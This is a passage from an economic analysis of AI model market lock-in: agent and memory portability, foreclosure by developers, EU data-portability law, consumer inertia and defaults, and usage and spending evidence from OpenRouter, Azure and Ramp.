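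Narayanan and Kapur think the way out is to sell products and agents built on top of the models. One of their examples is the "digital worker", an agent that belongs to a team and learns how it operates. They see Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first from a major developer. An agent in the retailer's refunds department might learn over a year which suppliers accept late returns and which complaints the manager wants to see personally. If nobody has written these rules down, the retailer cannot put them into a prompt for a replacement, and it cannot test whether the replacement follows rules it does not know it has. Staff who have stopped doing the work may not be able to teach the new agent. Narayanan and Kapur expect "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired" unless developers deliberately make such agents portable.

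This kind of lock-in is mostly a forecast so far. Narayanan and Kapur point out that much of the data an agent needs is in systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which AI developers do not control. If open standards make the agent software easy to replace, the profits may go to the customers or to the firms that install agents for them. A retailer that required its agent to save what it learned to the company's own files would also keep much of that knowledge when it changed agents.

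Narayanan and Kapur's survey of the debate shows that other writers disagree about who will make the profits. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects a shortage of computing power to keep developers' margins high. Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect hardware makers and the companies that apply models to capture most of the value. Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, thinks railways and telephone companies are a poor guide to an unregulated industry because regulation kept their profits down. Nathan Lambert predicts that frontier developers will let their API businesses decline and keep their best models for their own more profitable products.

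Anthropic's results do not yet show the thin margins that the theory predicts. According to Kahn, it spent $2.4 billion on producing tokens for customers in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of its revenue, though it spent four times as much on computing for research. Narayanan and Kapur would reply that computing power is scarce for now and that models are still improving fast enough for customers to pay extra for the newest ones. The argument also depends on separating plain API access from agents such as Claude Code, but the figures combine them because companies can pay for either by the token.

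### When a provider competes with its customers

A developer that sells its own agents and applications competes with companies that build theirs on its API. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models the developer's incentive to give its own application fast, reliable access to the model and give rival applications slower responses or fewer features. Economists call this foreclosure, which is when a company controls something its rivals need and uses that control to weaken them in another market.

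In the model, one developer supplies several equally good rivals and also sells an application of its own. It serves its own application better than theirs if

α·m·S·[(1 − S) + s] > p·ρ·η / q

The left side is what the developer gains in the market for applications. On that side, α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model service, m is the developer's profit per customer, S is the market share of its own application and s is each rival's share. The right side is the API revenue it loses if it serves rivals badly. On that side, p is the API price, ρ is the probability that a rival uses the API, q is the quality of service that rivals receive, and η measures how strongly rivals respond to a change in that quality, whether by closing down or by moving to another provider.

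Suppose α is 0.6, m is 2, S is 0.3 and s is 0.1. The left side is then 0.6 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.288. If p is 0.4, ρ and q are both 0.8 and η is 0.5, the right side is 0.2, so the developer favours its own application. If routers then make it easier for rivals to leave and η doubles to 1, with everything else unchanged, the right side rises to 0.4 and the developer no longer gains by treating rivals worse.

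A developer can serve its own application better than its rivals' without sabotaging them. In this example, 0.252 of the 0.288 comes from serving the developer's own application well, and only 0.036 comes from making rivals worse. A regulator who found that Claude Code ran faster than a competitor using the same model would still need to find out whether Anthropic had slowed the competitor down.

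Besanson's model includes only one developer with an API, whereas real application makers can choose among at least three. Besanson acknowledges that routers and similar software weaken the incentive to discriminate, and expects discrimination to be worst where a product depends on features of one model. The paper also considers a developer that gives its strongest model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Switching does not help an excluded company if no other developer has a model as good.

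Developers have openly refused to serve competitors. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without approval. OpenAI's and Google's narrower terms forbid using their services or outputs to develop competing models. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy, and later OpenAI itself. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Each case involved a rival model developer or a company about to join one. Anthropic's terms appear to allow it to cut off an ordinary application maker too, but these cases do not show that it would.

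Brookings doubts that refusing to serve an application maker would work at present, because the application maker can turn to another developer or to a Chinese open-weight model, as Cursor did for its own coding model. But it warns that the three largest American developers are all moving into business applications and could all start enforcing their terms. This threat gives application makers a reason to keep a second provider tested and ready, which also lowers the cost of switching for other reasons.

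### What the EU Data Act covers

Narayanan and Kapur want portability rules before lock-in becomes established. The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, already contains some. It gives customers in the EU the right to move between suppliers of "data processing services", wherever the supplier is based. A supplier cannot require more than two months' notice, and it must normally complete the transfer within 30 days after that, though it can take up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must let the customer export its data, and from January 12, 2027 it cannot charge for the switch.

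The Act does not name model APIs, but an API that thousands of companies share appears to fit its definition of a data processing service. The definition covers services that give customers on-demand access, over a network, to a shared pool of computing resources that they can scale up and down with little effort from the supplier. It was written with cloud computing in mind, including software that customers use online. A provider could still argue that it sells answers and not access to computing resources.

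If the Act applies, the retailer can take away the documents it uploaded and its conversation records. It cannot demand anything that contains the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property, which rules out the model's weights and probably its hidden reasoning. A fine-tuned model is harder to classify, because the customer's data shaped it but most of it is the provider's work.

The Act also does not require the new model to behave like the old one. Only suppliers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, have to help a customer achieve equivalent results with a new supplier. Other suppliers must offer open interfaces and export data in a common format. The retailer would therefore still have to pay for new prompts, testing and security approval, which make up most of its cost of switching. The ban on switching charges does not cover early termination penalties, so a customer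 that has committed to a minimum spend may have to pay a large sum to leave.

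## What keeps a consumer with one AI assistant

A person who uses an assistant at home doesn't have to run tests or a security review, and usually has no long contract. Trying a rival takes minutes and is often free. Apart from the quality of the answers, they might stay with an assistant because it remembers things about them, because they are used to it or fond of it, because they subscribe to it, or because it is already on their phone.

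### How many people use each assistant

ChatGPT has the largest audience. OpenAI's figures for early December 2026 show about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including business accounts (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). Roughly one user in twelve pays. Google's chief executive said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). That is a monthly count, up by 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Monthly counts include people who opened the app only once that month, so comparing this figure with ChatGPT's weekly count overstates Gemini's relative audience.

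Anthropic publishes no count for Claude. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* sets the companies' figures beside estimates by Sensor Tower, a firm that applies one method to every app:

| Assistant | Company's latest count | Sensor Tower's monthly estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly | About 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 1 billion monthly | 662 million |
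| Claude | None published | About 245 million |

Google's own figure for Gemini that May was 900 million, over a third more than Sensor Tower's. Claude has grown fastest. Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app went from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. It is still far behind in the United States, where EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4 per cent of internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, against 21.8 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

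### People who use several assistants

Those totals count many people more than once. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, March 2026) reports 388 survey responses collected in two rounds in late 2025, and bases its comparisons of assistants on the 237 people in the second round. The 170 active users in that round who gave complete answers had used an average of 2.83 assistants. About 82 per cent had used at least two, and 53 per cent at least three.

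The sample poorly represents the general public. Awan and colleagues recruited mostly through Reddit forums about AI and through professional networks. Nearly 80 per cent of respondents used an assistant daily, and software developers were the largest occupational group. Awan and colleagues also asked which assistants people had used in the past six months, so someone who had switched from ChatGPT to Claude in that time would count as using both. The average therefore reflects switching and brief trials as well as multi-homing.

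Awan and colleagues call switching costs "negligible" because a user can open another browser tab, but trying a rival is not the same as giving up the old assistant. They came closer to measuring what keeps users when they asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. About 44 per cent said they would keep their plan, 22 per cent would downgrade, 20 per cent would go to a competitor and 15 per cent would stop using AI tools. The increase is $5 a month on a $20 subscription, so by their own account a fifth of these subscribers valued everything that tied them to ChatGPT, including any preference for it, at less than $5 a month, though people do not always act on such answers.

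The survey also suggests that a first assistant has an advantage. Of 139 ChatGPT users, 100 had started with it, and they rated it 4.16 out of 5. Those who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues think the first group may judge every assistant by the one they learned on. But people who tried ChatGPT first and disliked it may have stopped using it, which would leave them out of the comparison.

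### What an assistant remembers

An assistant's provider stores transcripts of past conversations and any standing instructions the user has written. It also stores notes or summaries, called memory, that the system makes from conversations and adds to the prompt in later ones. ChatGPT has saved individual notes since 2024, and since April 2025 it has also drawn on earlier conversations more generally.

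Suppose a woman has told her assistant over two years that she has a nut allergy, two children and a half-finished novel. She might need ten minutes to repeat the main facts to a new assistant. She would find it harder to pass on preferences she never stated, such as how bluntly she likes her chapters criticised, because she may not know what the old assistant had inferred.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their conversations. A ChatGPT user can also read and copy the notes saved in its memory, but there is no complete list of what the system draws from old conversations.

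Rivals have built tools to carry over what a user's old assistant remembers. Anthropic released one in March 2026. It gives the user a prompt that asks the old assistant to write out everything it remembers, and the user then pastes the answer into Claude. Google added a similar tool to Gemini later that month, along with a way to upload an exported archive of old conversations.

Memory import tools transfer plain facts easily, and a user can check the list of facts before importing it. But the old assistant writes that list, and the user may not notice what it leaves out. Anthropic described its tool as experimental and warned that Claude might not keep personal details unrelated to work, because its memory focuses on work. Users also have to set up scheduled tasks and connections to other apps again. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how much an imported memory improves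 the new assistant's answers.

Memory probably did little to keep people with one assistant when Awan and colleagues ran their survey, since it was the second most common thing people wished their assistant did better (19 of 159 answers). Agents that work in the background could make it matter more. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes personal agents called dots, available to subscribers, that "learn what matters to you" and handle continuing jobs such as watching for flats to rent or catching an unexpected rise in a bill. An agent like this gathers information its user never typed. 송 (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, that users cannot delete a dot's memories one by one. This limit applies to deletion rather than export, but it suggests that users have less control over these memories than over ChatGPT's saved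 notes.

### The European right to take data elsewhere

European law gives consumers some help with switching. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a machine-readable format, and pass it to another. They can also ask the first company to send it directly, where that is technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means and relies on the person's consent or on a contract with them.

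Under European regulators' guidance, the right to data portability covers data that users have "provided", which includes data a company observes from their use of a service but not conclusions the company draws from it. The right therefore covers a user's messages to an assistant, which people can mostly download already, but probably not the assistant's summary of the user's character and tastes, which is the hardest part to rebuild.

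The GDPR's separate right of access, in Article 15, does cover such conclusions when they are personal data. It does not require the same machine-readable format, but that matters less here because a language model can read ordinary text. A European user could in principle request the old assistant's profile and give it to the new one. However, the company normally has a month to answer, and no rule requires the new assistant's developer to make good use of the file.

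The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to offer continuous, real-time data portability. Its list of services includes virtual assistants, but by early 2026 the European Commission had not designated any AI assistant under it.

### Habit and inattention

The best evidence on consumer inertia comes from web search, where switching is about as easy as it is between assistants. In the field experiment by Allcott and colleagues, first circulated in January 2025, 2,354 desktop users installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. At the start, 96 per cent of them used Google for most searches. Besides a control group there were three main treatments:

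- People in the first group had to choose a search engine and received help in setting it up.
- The second group received an offer of $10 to make the other search engine their default for two days, with no instructions afterwards.
- The third received an offer, usually of $10, to use the other one for two weeks, and then had to choose.

Requiring Google users to choose a search engine had little effect, as only 1.2 per cent of those in the first group picked Bing. In the third group, 58 per cent of Google users accepted $10 to try Bing for a fortnight, and a third of those kept it when the payments ended and they had to choose. That is about 19 per cent of everyone offered the money. Both groups faced the same choice, so the fortnight's experience of Bing probably explains the difference. Two-thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

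Nobody asked the second group which search engine they wanted. Of the Google users in this group who took the $10, 66 per cent were still using Bing after a week and 46 per cent after two months, though they had agreed to only two days. Among those who had stayed with Bing, 38 per cent said they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy to.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that switching costs were negligible but that 34 per cent of users were persistently inattentive. In their simulations, removing all the frictions, including users' mistaken beliefs about quality, raises Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent. A screen that makes Chrome users choose a search engine at installation adds only 1.3 points. Making Bing everyone's default adds 39 points but leaves many people with a search engine they like less, at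 a cost of $73 per consumer a year. A better compromise is to start the browser with Bing and show the choice screen some time later, which reduces Google's share by 15 points and leaves consumers about as well off as before.

The participants were better educated and richer than American adults in general, and the results don't cover phones. Inertia should also be weaker for assistants than for search engines, because people who type into a browser's address bar use the default search engine without thinking about it, while people who want ChatGPT usually open ChatGPT. Still, a large lead in users may partly be due to many people never having tried anything else. Most of the heavy users in Awan and colleagues' survey have tried a rival, but ChatGPT's more casual users may be closer to the Google users who had never tried Bing for two weeks.

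### Attachment to GPT-4o

Some people stay because they are fond of an assistant. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed ChatGPT's previous default model, GPT-4o, from the menu. GPT-4o was warm and often flattering, and many users found GPT-5 cold. Some wrote that they had lost a friend, and others wrote that the writing routines they had built around GPT-4o no longer worked. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

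In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. Users protested again, under the slogan "keep4o", but this time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal.

By then only subscribers could select GPT-4o, so its share among people who could choose it was higher than 0.1 per cent. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users that month and more than 50 million paying consumers. If the 0.1 per cent refers to weekly users, it comes to about 900,000 people, or nearly 2 per cent of subscribers. If it refers to daily users, the number is smaller. The figure also leaves out people who gave up on GPT-4o when OpenAI moved it behind a paywall.

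Users attached to GPT-4o were loyal mainly to the model. Many threatened to cancel when OpenAI replaced it, whereas people loyal to the company would have accepted the replacement. The attachment helped OpenAI while it offered GPT-4o, because no rival could run the model without its weights, which were closed. But OpenAI could keep these customers only by continuing to run an old model alongside its new ones. Once it stopped, they had to get used to an unfamiliar manner whether they stayed or left, so leaving took little extra effort. A rival could also win some of them by training a warmer model.

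A developer might avoid this problem by keeping a consistent personality from one model to the next. Users would then be attached to the product more than to any single version, which would give them a reason to stay through each upgrade.

### Subscriptions

Most consumer plans run from month to month, so a subscriber can leave at the end of any month without penalty. Paying for one assistant may make people less willing to pay for a second, but they can still use a rival's free version.

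Subscriptions also renew automatically. The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney found that cancellations jumped when subscribers' payment cards were replaced, which forced them to decide whether to continue. Many had evidently been paying for services they no longer valued enough to choose. Automatic renewal presumably keeps some people subscribed to AI assistants too, though it cannot affect the eleven in twelve ChatGPT users who pay nothing.

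Bundles can keep customers longer. Suppose Google charges $20 a month for a plan that includes a better version of Gemini and storage that the customer would otherwise buy for $10. A customer who cancels and buys the storage separately saves only $10, so a rival assistant that charges $20 has to be worth $10 a month more to them than Gemini. A company that sells only an assistant cannot offer storage with it.

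Developers have also given subscriptions away to gain users, which fits the theory that companies offer bargains first and raise prices later. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of its cheapest paid plan, and Google offered customers of the phone company Jio 18 free months of a more expensive plan. The number of users who stay once they have to pay will be a better measure of loyalty than the number who accepted.

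### The boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026

Consumers gained a political reason to switch assistants in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Some users did switch. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the next day. Sensor Tower estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before, and that downloads of Claude rose by about half.

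The number of people who moved is much less certain. Clark, in *The End of LLM Loyalty*, writes that 1.5 million users quickly switched from ChatGPT to Claude, but cites no source. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, published the same number, but it was counting people who had "taken action", which included sharing a message or signing up on the campaign's website as well as cancelling a subscription. Even if all of them had switched, they would be under 0.2 per cent of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and ChatGPT had gained another 300 million by late September.

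By any of these figures, Claude grew far more in 2026 than the boycott can explain. App data also cannot show how many new users gave up ChatGPT, since a person can remove an app and keep the account, or install Claude and use both. The episode is good evidence that consumers who want to leave ChatGPT can do so in an afternoon, and that very few of its users wanted to.

### Defaults and access to distribution

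Porter's barrier of unequal access to distribution is easiest to see on a phone, where the button or spoken phrase that summons an assistant opens only one. Google can make Gemini that assistant on Android phones, and Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp and Instagram.

Building an assistant into an existing phone system or social network brings in users quickly. By the companies' own counts in The News in Data, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months and Gemini in about 41. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users, but OpenAI had no phone system or social network of its own to start from. Porter notes that a newcomer shut out of the usual channels can create its own, as low-cost airlines did by selling tickets online. OpenAI did much the same with a website and an app, although it had hardly any competition when it started.

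A developer can also supply the model behind a default assistant without owning the assistant. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next version of Siri, the iPhone's assistant, would rely on Gemini models. Google gains revenue, but the customer sees Siri, and Apple controls the default and can later buy its models from someone else.

American courts have limited how Google can use its money and its other products to secure default placement. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. His September 2025 remedies also cover the Gemini app, because he did not want Google to repeat in AI what it had done in search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for Gemini or require phone makers to carry Gemini to get its app store. It may still pay for default placement, but an order in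 December limited such contracts to one year. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI developers that offer search.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February. If the search experiment is a guide, the remedies will help rivals somewhat but not remove the advantage of being the default. A phone maker can now offer ChatGPT alongside Gemini, but Google can still outbid OpenAI for the default spot, and inattentive users will keep the default assistant. The remedies also leave Google free to build Gemini into its own phones and browser.

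### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta went beyond favouring its own assistant in October 2025, when it changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to ban general-purpose AI chatbots from January 15, 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used it that way.

People who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp could link their conversations to a ChatGPT account before WhatsApp's ban on the chatbot took effect. Microsoft's Copilot had let people chat on WhatsApp without signing in, so they had no account to move their history to. Losing WhatsApp inconvenienced OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users elsewhere. It was a bigger threat to small companies such as Luzia, a Spanish start-up whose assistant began as a WhatsApp chatbot.

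Meta argued that the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes, and that their makers could reach people through app stores and websites. But Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban during its investigation, and Brazil's did the same in January. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta it intended to impose a similar order. Meta responded in March by agreeing to admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months, charging roughly 5 to 13 euro cents per message, depending on the country.

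At 20 replies a day, that fee comes to €30 to €80 per user each month, more than most people pay for a subscription. A start-up with a free assistant could not afford it for long.

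## What usage and spending records show about loyalty

If customers are locked in, a leading developer should keep them even after a rival releases a better or cheaper model. To test this, a researcher would ideally track the same customers before and after a rival's release and see who switched.

Most published records give only totals for each model or developer. A total can hold steady while half of a developer's customers leave and others replace them.

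### Changes of leader on OpenRouter

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different AI models and publishes how many tokens each one processes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) collects these figures. Early in 2025, after the releases of Claude 3.5 and 3.7, Anthropic's models handled as much as half of OpenRouter's tokens. Google then took the lead with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, reaching just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year. xAI led for a time after it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August.

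Concentration changed much less than the ranking of developers. The top developer at any given time held 25 to 50 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens throughout the year, and the second held 15 to 30 per cent. OpenRouter therefore had a few large suppliers all year, but being the largest did not make a developer's position secure.

Individual models gained and lost share even faster. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of tokens, up from about 30 per cent in September. None of the ten had been on the market in February.

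Counting every change of model as a switch exaggerates how readily customers leave a developer, because many are only upgrading to the same developer's newer model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell very little. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in much the same way.

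Even xAI's success began mainly with new usage rather than with customers leaving its rivals. When Grok Code Fast 1 was released, Demirer and colleagues found no immediate fall in the use of other popular models, while OpenRouter's total traffic rose unusually fast. Google and Anthropic therefore lost share at first mainly because the total had grown. The study covered only about 20 days on either side of each release, so it could have missed customers who moved later. If a large app joined OpenRouter in the same weeks, that could also have distorted the result.

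Customers who want a new model seem to adopt it quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that use of a new model grows fast and then levels off within weeks.

OpenRouter's customers are probably less loyal than most. Many are young companies that build apps, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent tokens. Companies also have more reason to use a router if they expect to change models often. OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's tokens, according to *AI Premium* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). Rapid turnover on OpenRouter shows that some buyers can switch models easily, but a bank with a long security review may behave differently.

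### Using one model at a time

Demirer and colleagues studied individual firms' records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for July 2023 to June 2025. The share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from over 75 per cent to slightly more than half. Most firms that used several models still put over 90 per cent of their usage on one of them. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly trying out the other models.

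That is weak evidence of loyalty to a developer, because OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time. The data count a firm that ran its product on GPT-4o and tried GPT-4.1 as using two models, even though OpenAI made both. They also leave out purchases on other clouds, so a firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and bought Claude from Amazon counts as using one.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version in the Journal of Economic Perspectives in 2026. In its abstract, they again report frequent turnover among leading models and developers, based on OpenRouter data. They do not mention Azure or firms' use of several models in the abstract.

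Even perfect records of how many models each firm uses in a month could not show that firms are locked in. Suppose every firm uses exactly one developer's model, and a random 5 per cent of firms switch to another developer at the end of each month. Every firm would look loyal in each month's records, yet 46 per cent would have switched at least once after a year (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46).

Firms have good reason to use one model at a time even if they could switch easily. Each additional model needs its own prompts and tests, and that work is wasted unless the model does something better or more cheaply. A firm that uses three models may still be locked into all of them if it has built a different product around each.

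Borri and colleagues could follow individual customers. They were studying how demand for AI affects share prices, and OpenRouter gave them anonymous records of millions of accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. Whether these accounts seem loyal depends on the length of time considered:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that ever used at least two models | 60% |
| Accounts that ever used at least five models | 30% |
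| Days of use on which an account used at least two models | 32% |
| Share of a typical (median) account's tokens that went to its main model | 93% |

Most accounts tried more than one model, but on most days they used only one. Borri and colleagues emphasise how many models people use, an average of more than five per account. But the daily figures and token shares suggest less multi-homing than Fradkin found among apps on OpenRouter, where using several models at once was common. Apps may need different models for different features, whereas many accounts were barely used, with half of all accounts active on three days or fewer.

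The 93 per cent figure is also compatible with switching, because it covers an account's whole life and usage tends to grow. Suppose a start-up sends one million tokens to Claude in its first six months, then moves entirely to Gemini and sends 19 million in the next six. Gemini's share of the total is 95 per cent, so the start-up looks like a loyal Gemini customer even though it left Claude.

Borri and colleagues' figures suggest that many accounts switch models. The average account spanned 67 days from first use to last, but the average pairing of an account with a model lasted only 21 days. One account in ten lasted at least 243 days, while only one pairing in ten reached 65 days. Many of these pairings were brief trials, and some ended because the customer upgraded to the same developer's next model, so the figures do not measure how many customers a developer lost.

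The paper also says that 70 per cent of accounts used at least two "providers", but this does not resolve that question, because "providers" must mean the companies that run the models, several of which may offer the same one. If it meant developers, the figure could not exceed the 60 per cent of accounts that used at least two models.

### Early users who stay with a model

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, come closer to measuring loyalty. They all work for OpenRouter or a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenRouter. They grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they first used a model, then counted how many used it again in each later month.

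Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted. About 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, as were a similar share of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. People who adopted these models later were much less likely to stay. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never had a lasting group.

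Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. In their account, some users have a job that no existing model can do well enough. They try each new model until one succeeds, then build their software around it and stop looking. These users would stay both because the model fits the job and because leaving it has become expensive.

The behaviour of later users suggests that fit matters more than switching costs. To switch models, someone who built a product on Claude 4 Sonnet in August would have had to rewrite much the same prompts and repeat much the same tests as someone who built one in May. If those costs kept people from leaving, both groups should have stayed. But the groups may also have differed from the start, because people who adopt a model in its first weeks may be professionals who already have a task for it, while later groups may include more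 people who are just curious.

Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back. Among those who first used its R1 model in April 2025, the share who were active rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users tried alternatives and decided that DeepSeek suited them better. Their departure suggests that leaving was fairly easy. Their return seems to reflect preference more than lock-in, although returning is also easier for someone who has kept the old prompts.

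There is also some evidence of inertia. By October 2025, when about 40 per cent of the first Claude 4 Sonnet users were still active, Anthropic had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those who kept using the older model presumably had not finished testing the new one, or saw no reason to. However, the study counts users as retained in any month they return to the model, even if they send only a few requests. A company that had moved nearly all its work to the new model could therefore still count as retained, while one that had moved completely would count as lost, even though it was still Anthropic's customer.

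Users' response to prices is an even less reliable sign of lock-in. Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across the models on OpenRouter, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Customers might not switch to cheaper models because switching is difficult, or because the cheaper models are worse.

Demirer and colleagues avoided differences in model quality by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. Among these hosts, a 1 per cent lower price went with about 1.1 per cent more use. That is still a weak response, since customers can switch between them through OpenRouter with almost no effort. If only price mattered, the cheapest host would get nearly all the use. But some hosts are faster or more reliable than others, and some customers probably never compare them, so a weak response to price can occur even where switching costs hardly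 exist.

### Old versions that remain in use

Some customers do not switch even to newer models from the same developer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that measures and routes such requests. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models still received the most requests, although the company had since released V3.1 and V3.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use after newer Qwen models appeared. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise kept a substantial number of users after Claude 4 Sonnet replaced it as Anthropic's newest Sonnet model.

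Li and colleagues suggest that a company may keep using a model version because it has already passed the company's tests. They caution that their data cannot prove this, because the data do not follow the same customers over time. New customers might also choose an old model because it is cheap or more hosts offer it.

If this explanation is right, switching costs protect an old model from its own developer's new models as well as from rivals' models. This gives the developer limited protection, because once it retires a closed model, its customers have to test a replacement anyway. Another company can keep hosting an old open-weight model, but the developer earns nothing from that.

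### Businesses that pay for more than one developer

Spending records cover a wider range of companies than OpenRouter does. The payments company Ramp publishes a monthly index based on more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a business as using AI if the business paid anything for an AI product that month, as Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains. The table combines figures for May and July from Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, with October figures from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*:

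| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Paid for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41% | 39% | Not given |
| July | Almost 44% | About 40% | Nearly 56% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% |

By May, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in share of businesses, and its lead then grew from about two percentage points to about four. OpenAI's share also rose over those months, so it fell further behind without a net loss of customers. The index does not show how many businesses left either company, because new customers may have replaced them.

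The October figures show that many businesses use both Anthropic and OpenAI. The shares that paid each company add up to 85.4 per cent, but only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent must have paid both. That is half of the businesses that bought AI and about 70 per cent of OpenAI's customers. Ramp's data show much more multi-homing between developers than the Azure records could, because those covered mostly OpenAI's models.

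A business that pays both developers need not use them equally. A firm counts as an Anthropic customer if one employee has a $20 Claude subscription, even if the firm's software sends every request to OpenAI. Ramp's economist, Kharazian, finds that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In a sample of 85,000, that would be about 850 companies, mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. If these companies moved their work elsewhere but kept a few subscriptions, a developer could lose most of its revenue while the share of businesses paying it barely changed.

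Spending seems to respond to new models. Among Ramp's customers, OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, although it still had fewer business users. Kharazian attributed this to GPT-5.6 Sol's popularity with developers, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). He thought that high prices and regulators' data-retention rules had held back Anthropic's Fable 5. In October, spending on tokens grew by 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic.

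Kitson concludes that companies regularly switch vendors as new models appear. But many businesses pay both developers, so they may be sending more work to whichever has the better model that month. The effect on the developer's revenue is the same, but the customer avoids most of the cost of switching because it has already approved and tested both suppliers.

SpaceXAI, which now develops the Grok models, also seems to have grown through this kind of multi-homing. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid it rose from 4.1 per cent in September to 6.3 per cent in October. Over the same month, the share that paid for any AI rose by only one percentage point, Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points and OpenAI's did not change. Most of SpaceXAI's new customers were therefore probably businesses that already bought AI and added another supplier. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to make the market a three-way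 race and put pressure on prices, but one month of rapid growth is weak evidence that these customers will stay.

Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, and the index leaves out large corporations that manage their expenses through firms such as American Express. It may also miss AI that businesses buy through a cloud company, since Claude on an Amazon bill may look like a payment to Amazon. The missing companies probably have the most elaborate approval procedures and contracts, so they may be slower to switch AI providers than the companies the index covers.

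### Falling concentration

The market as a whole has become less concentrated. Du estimates its HHI at five dates and labels each one:

| Period | HHI | Du's label | Under current American guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
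| Early 2025 | 2,290 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |

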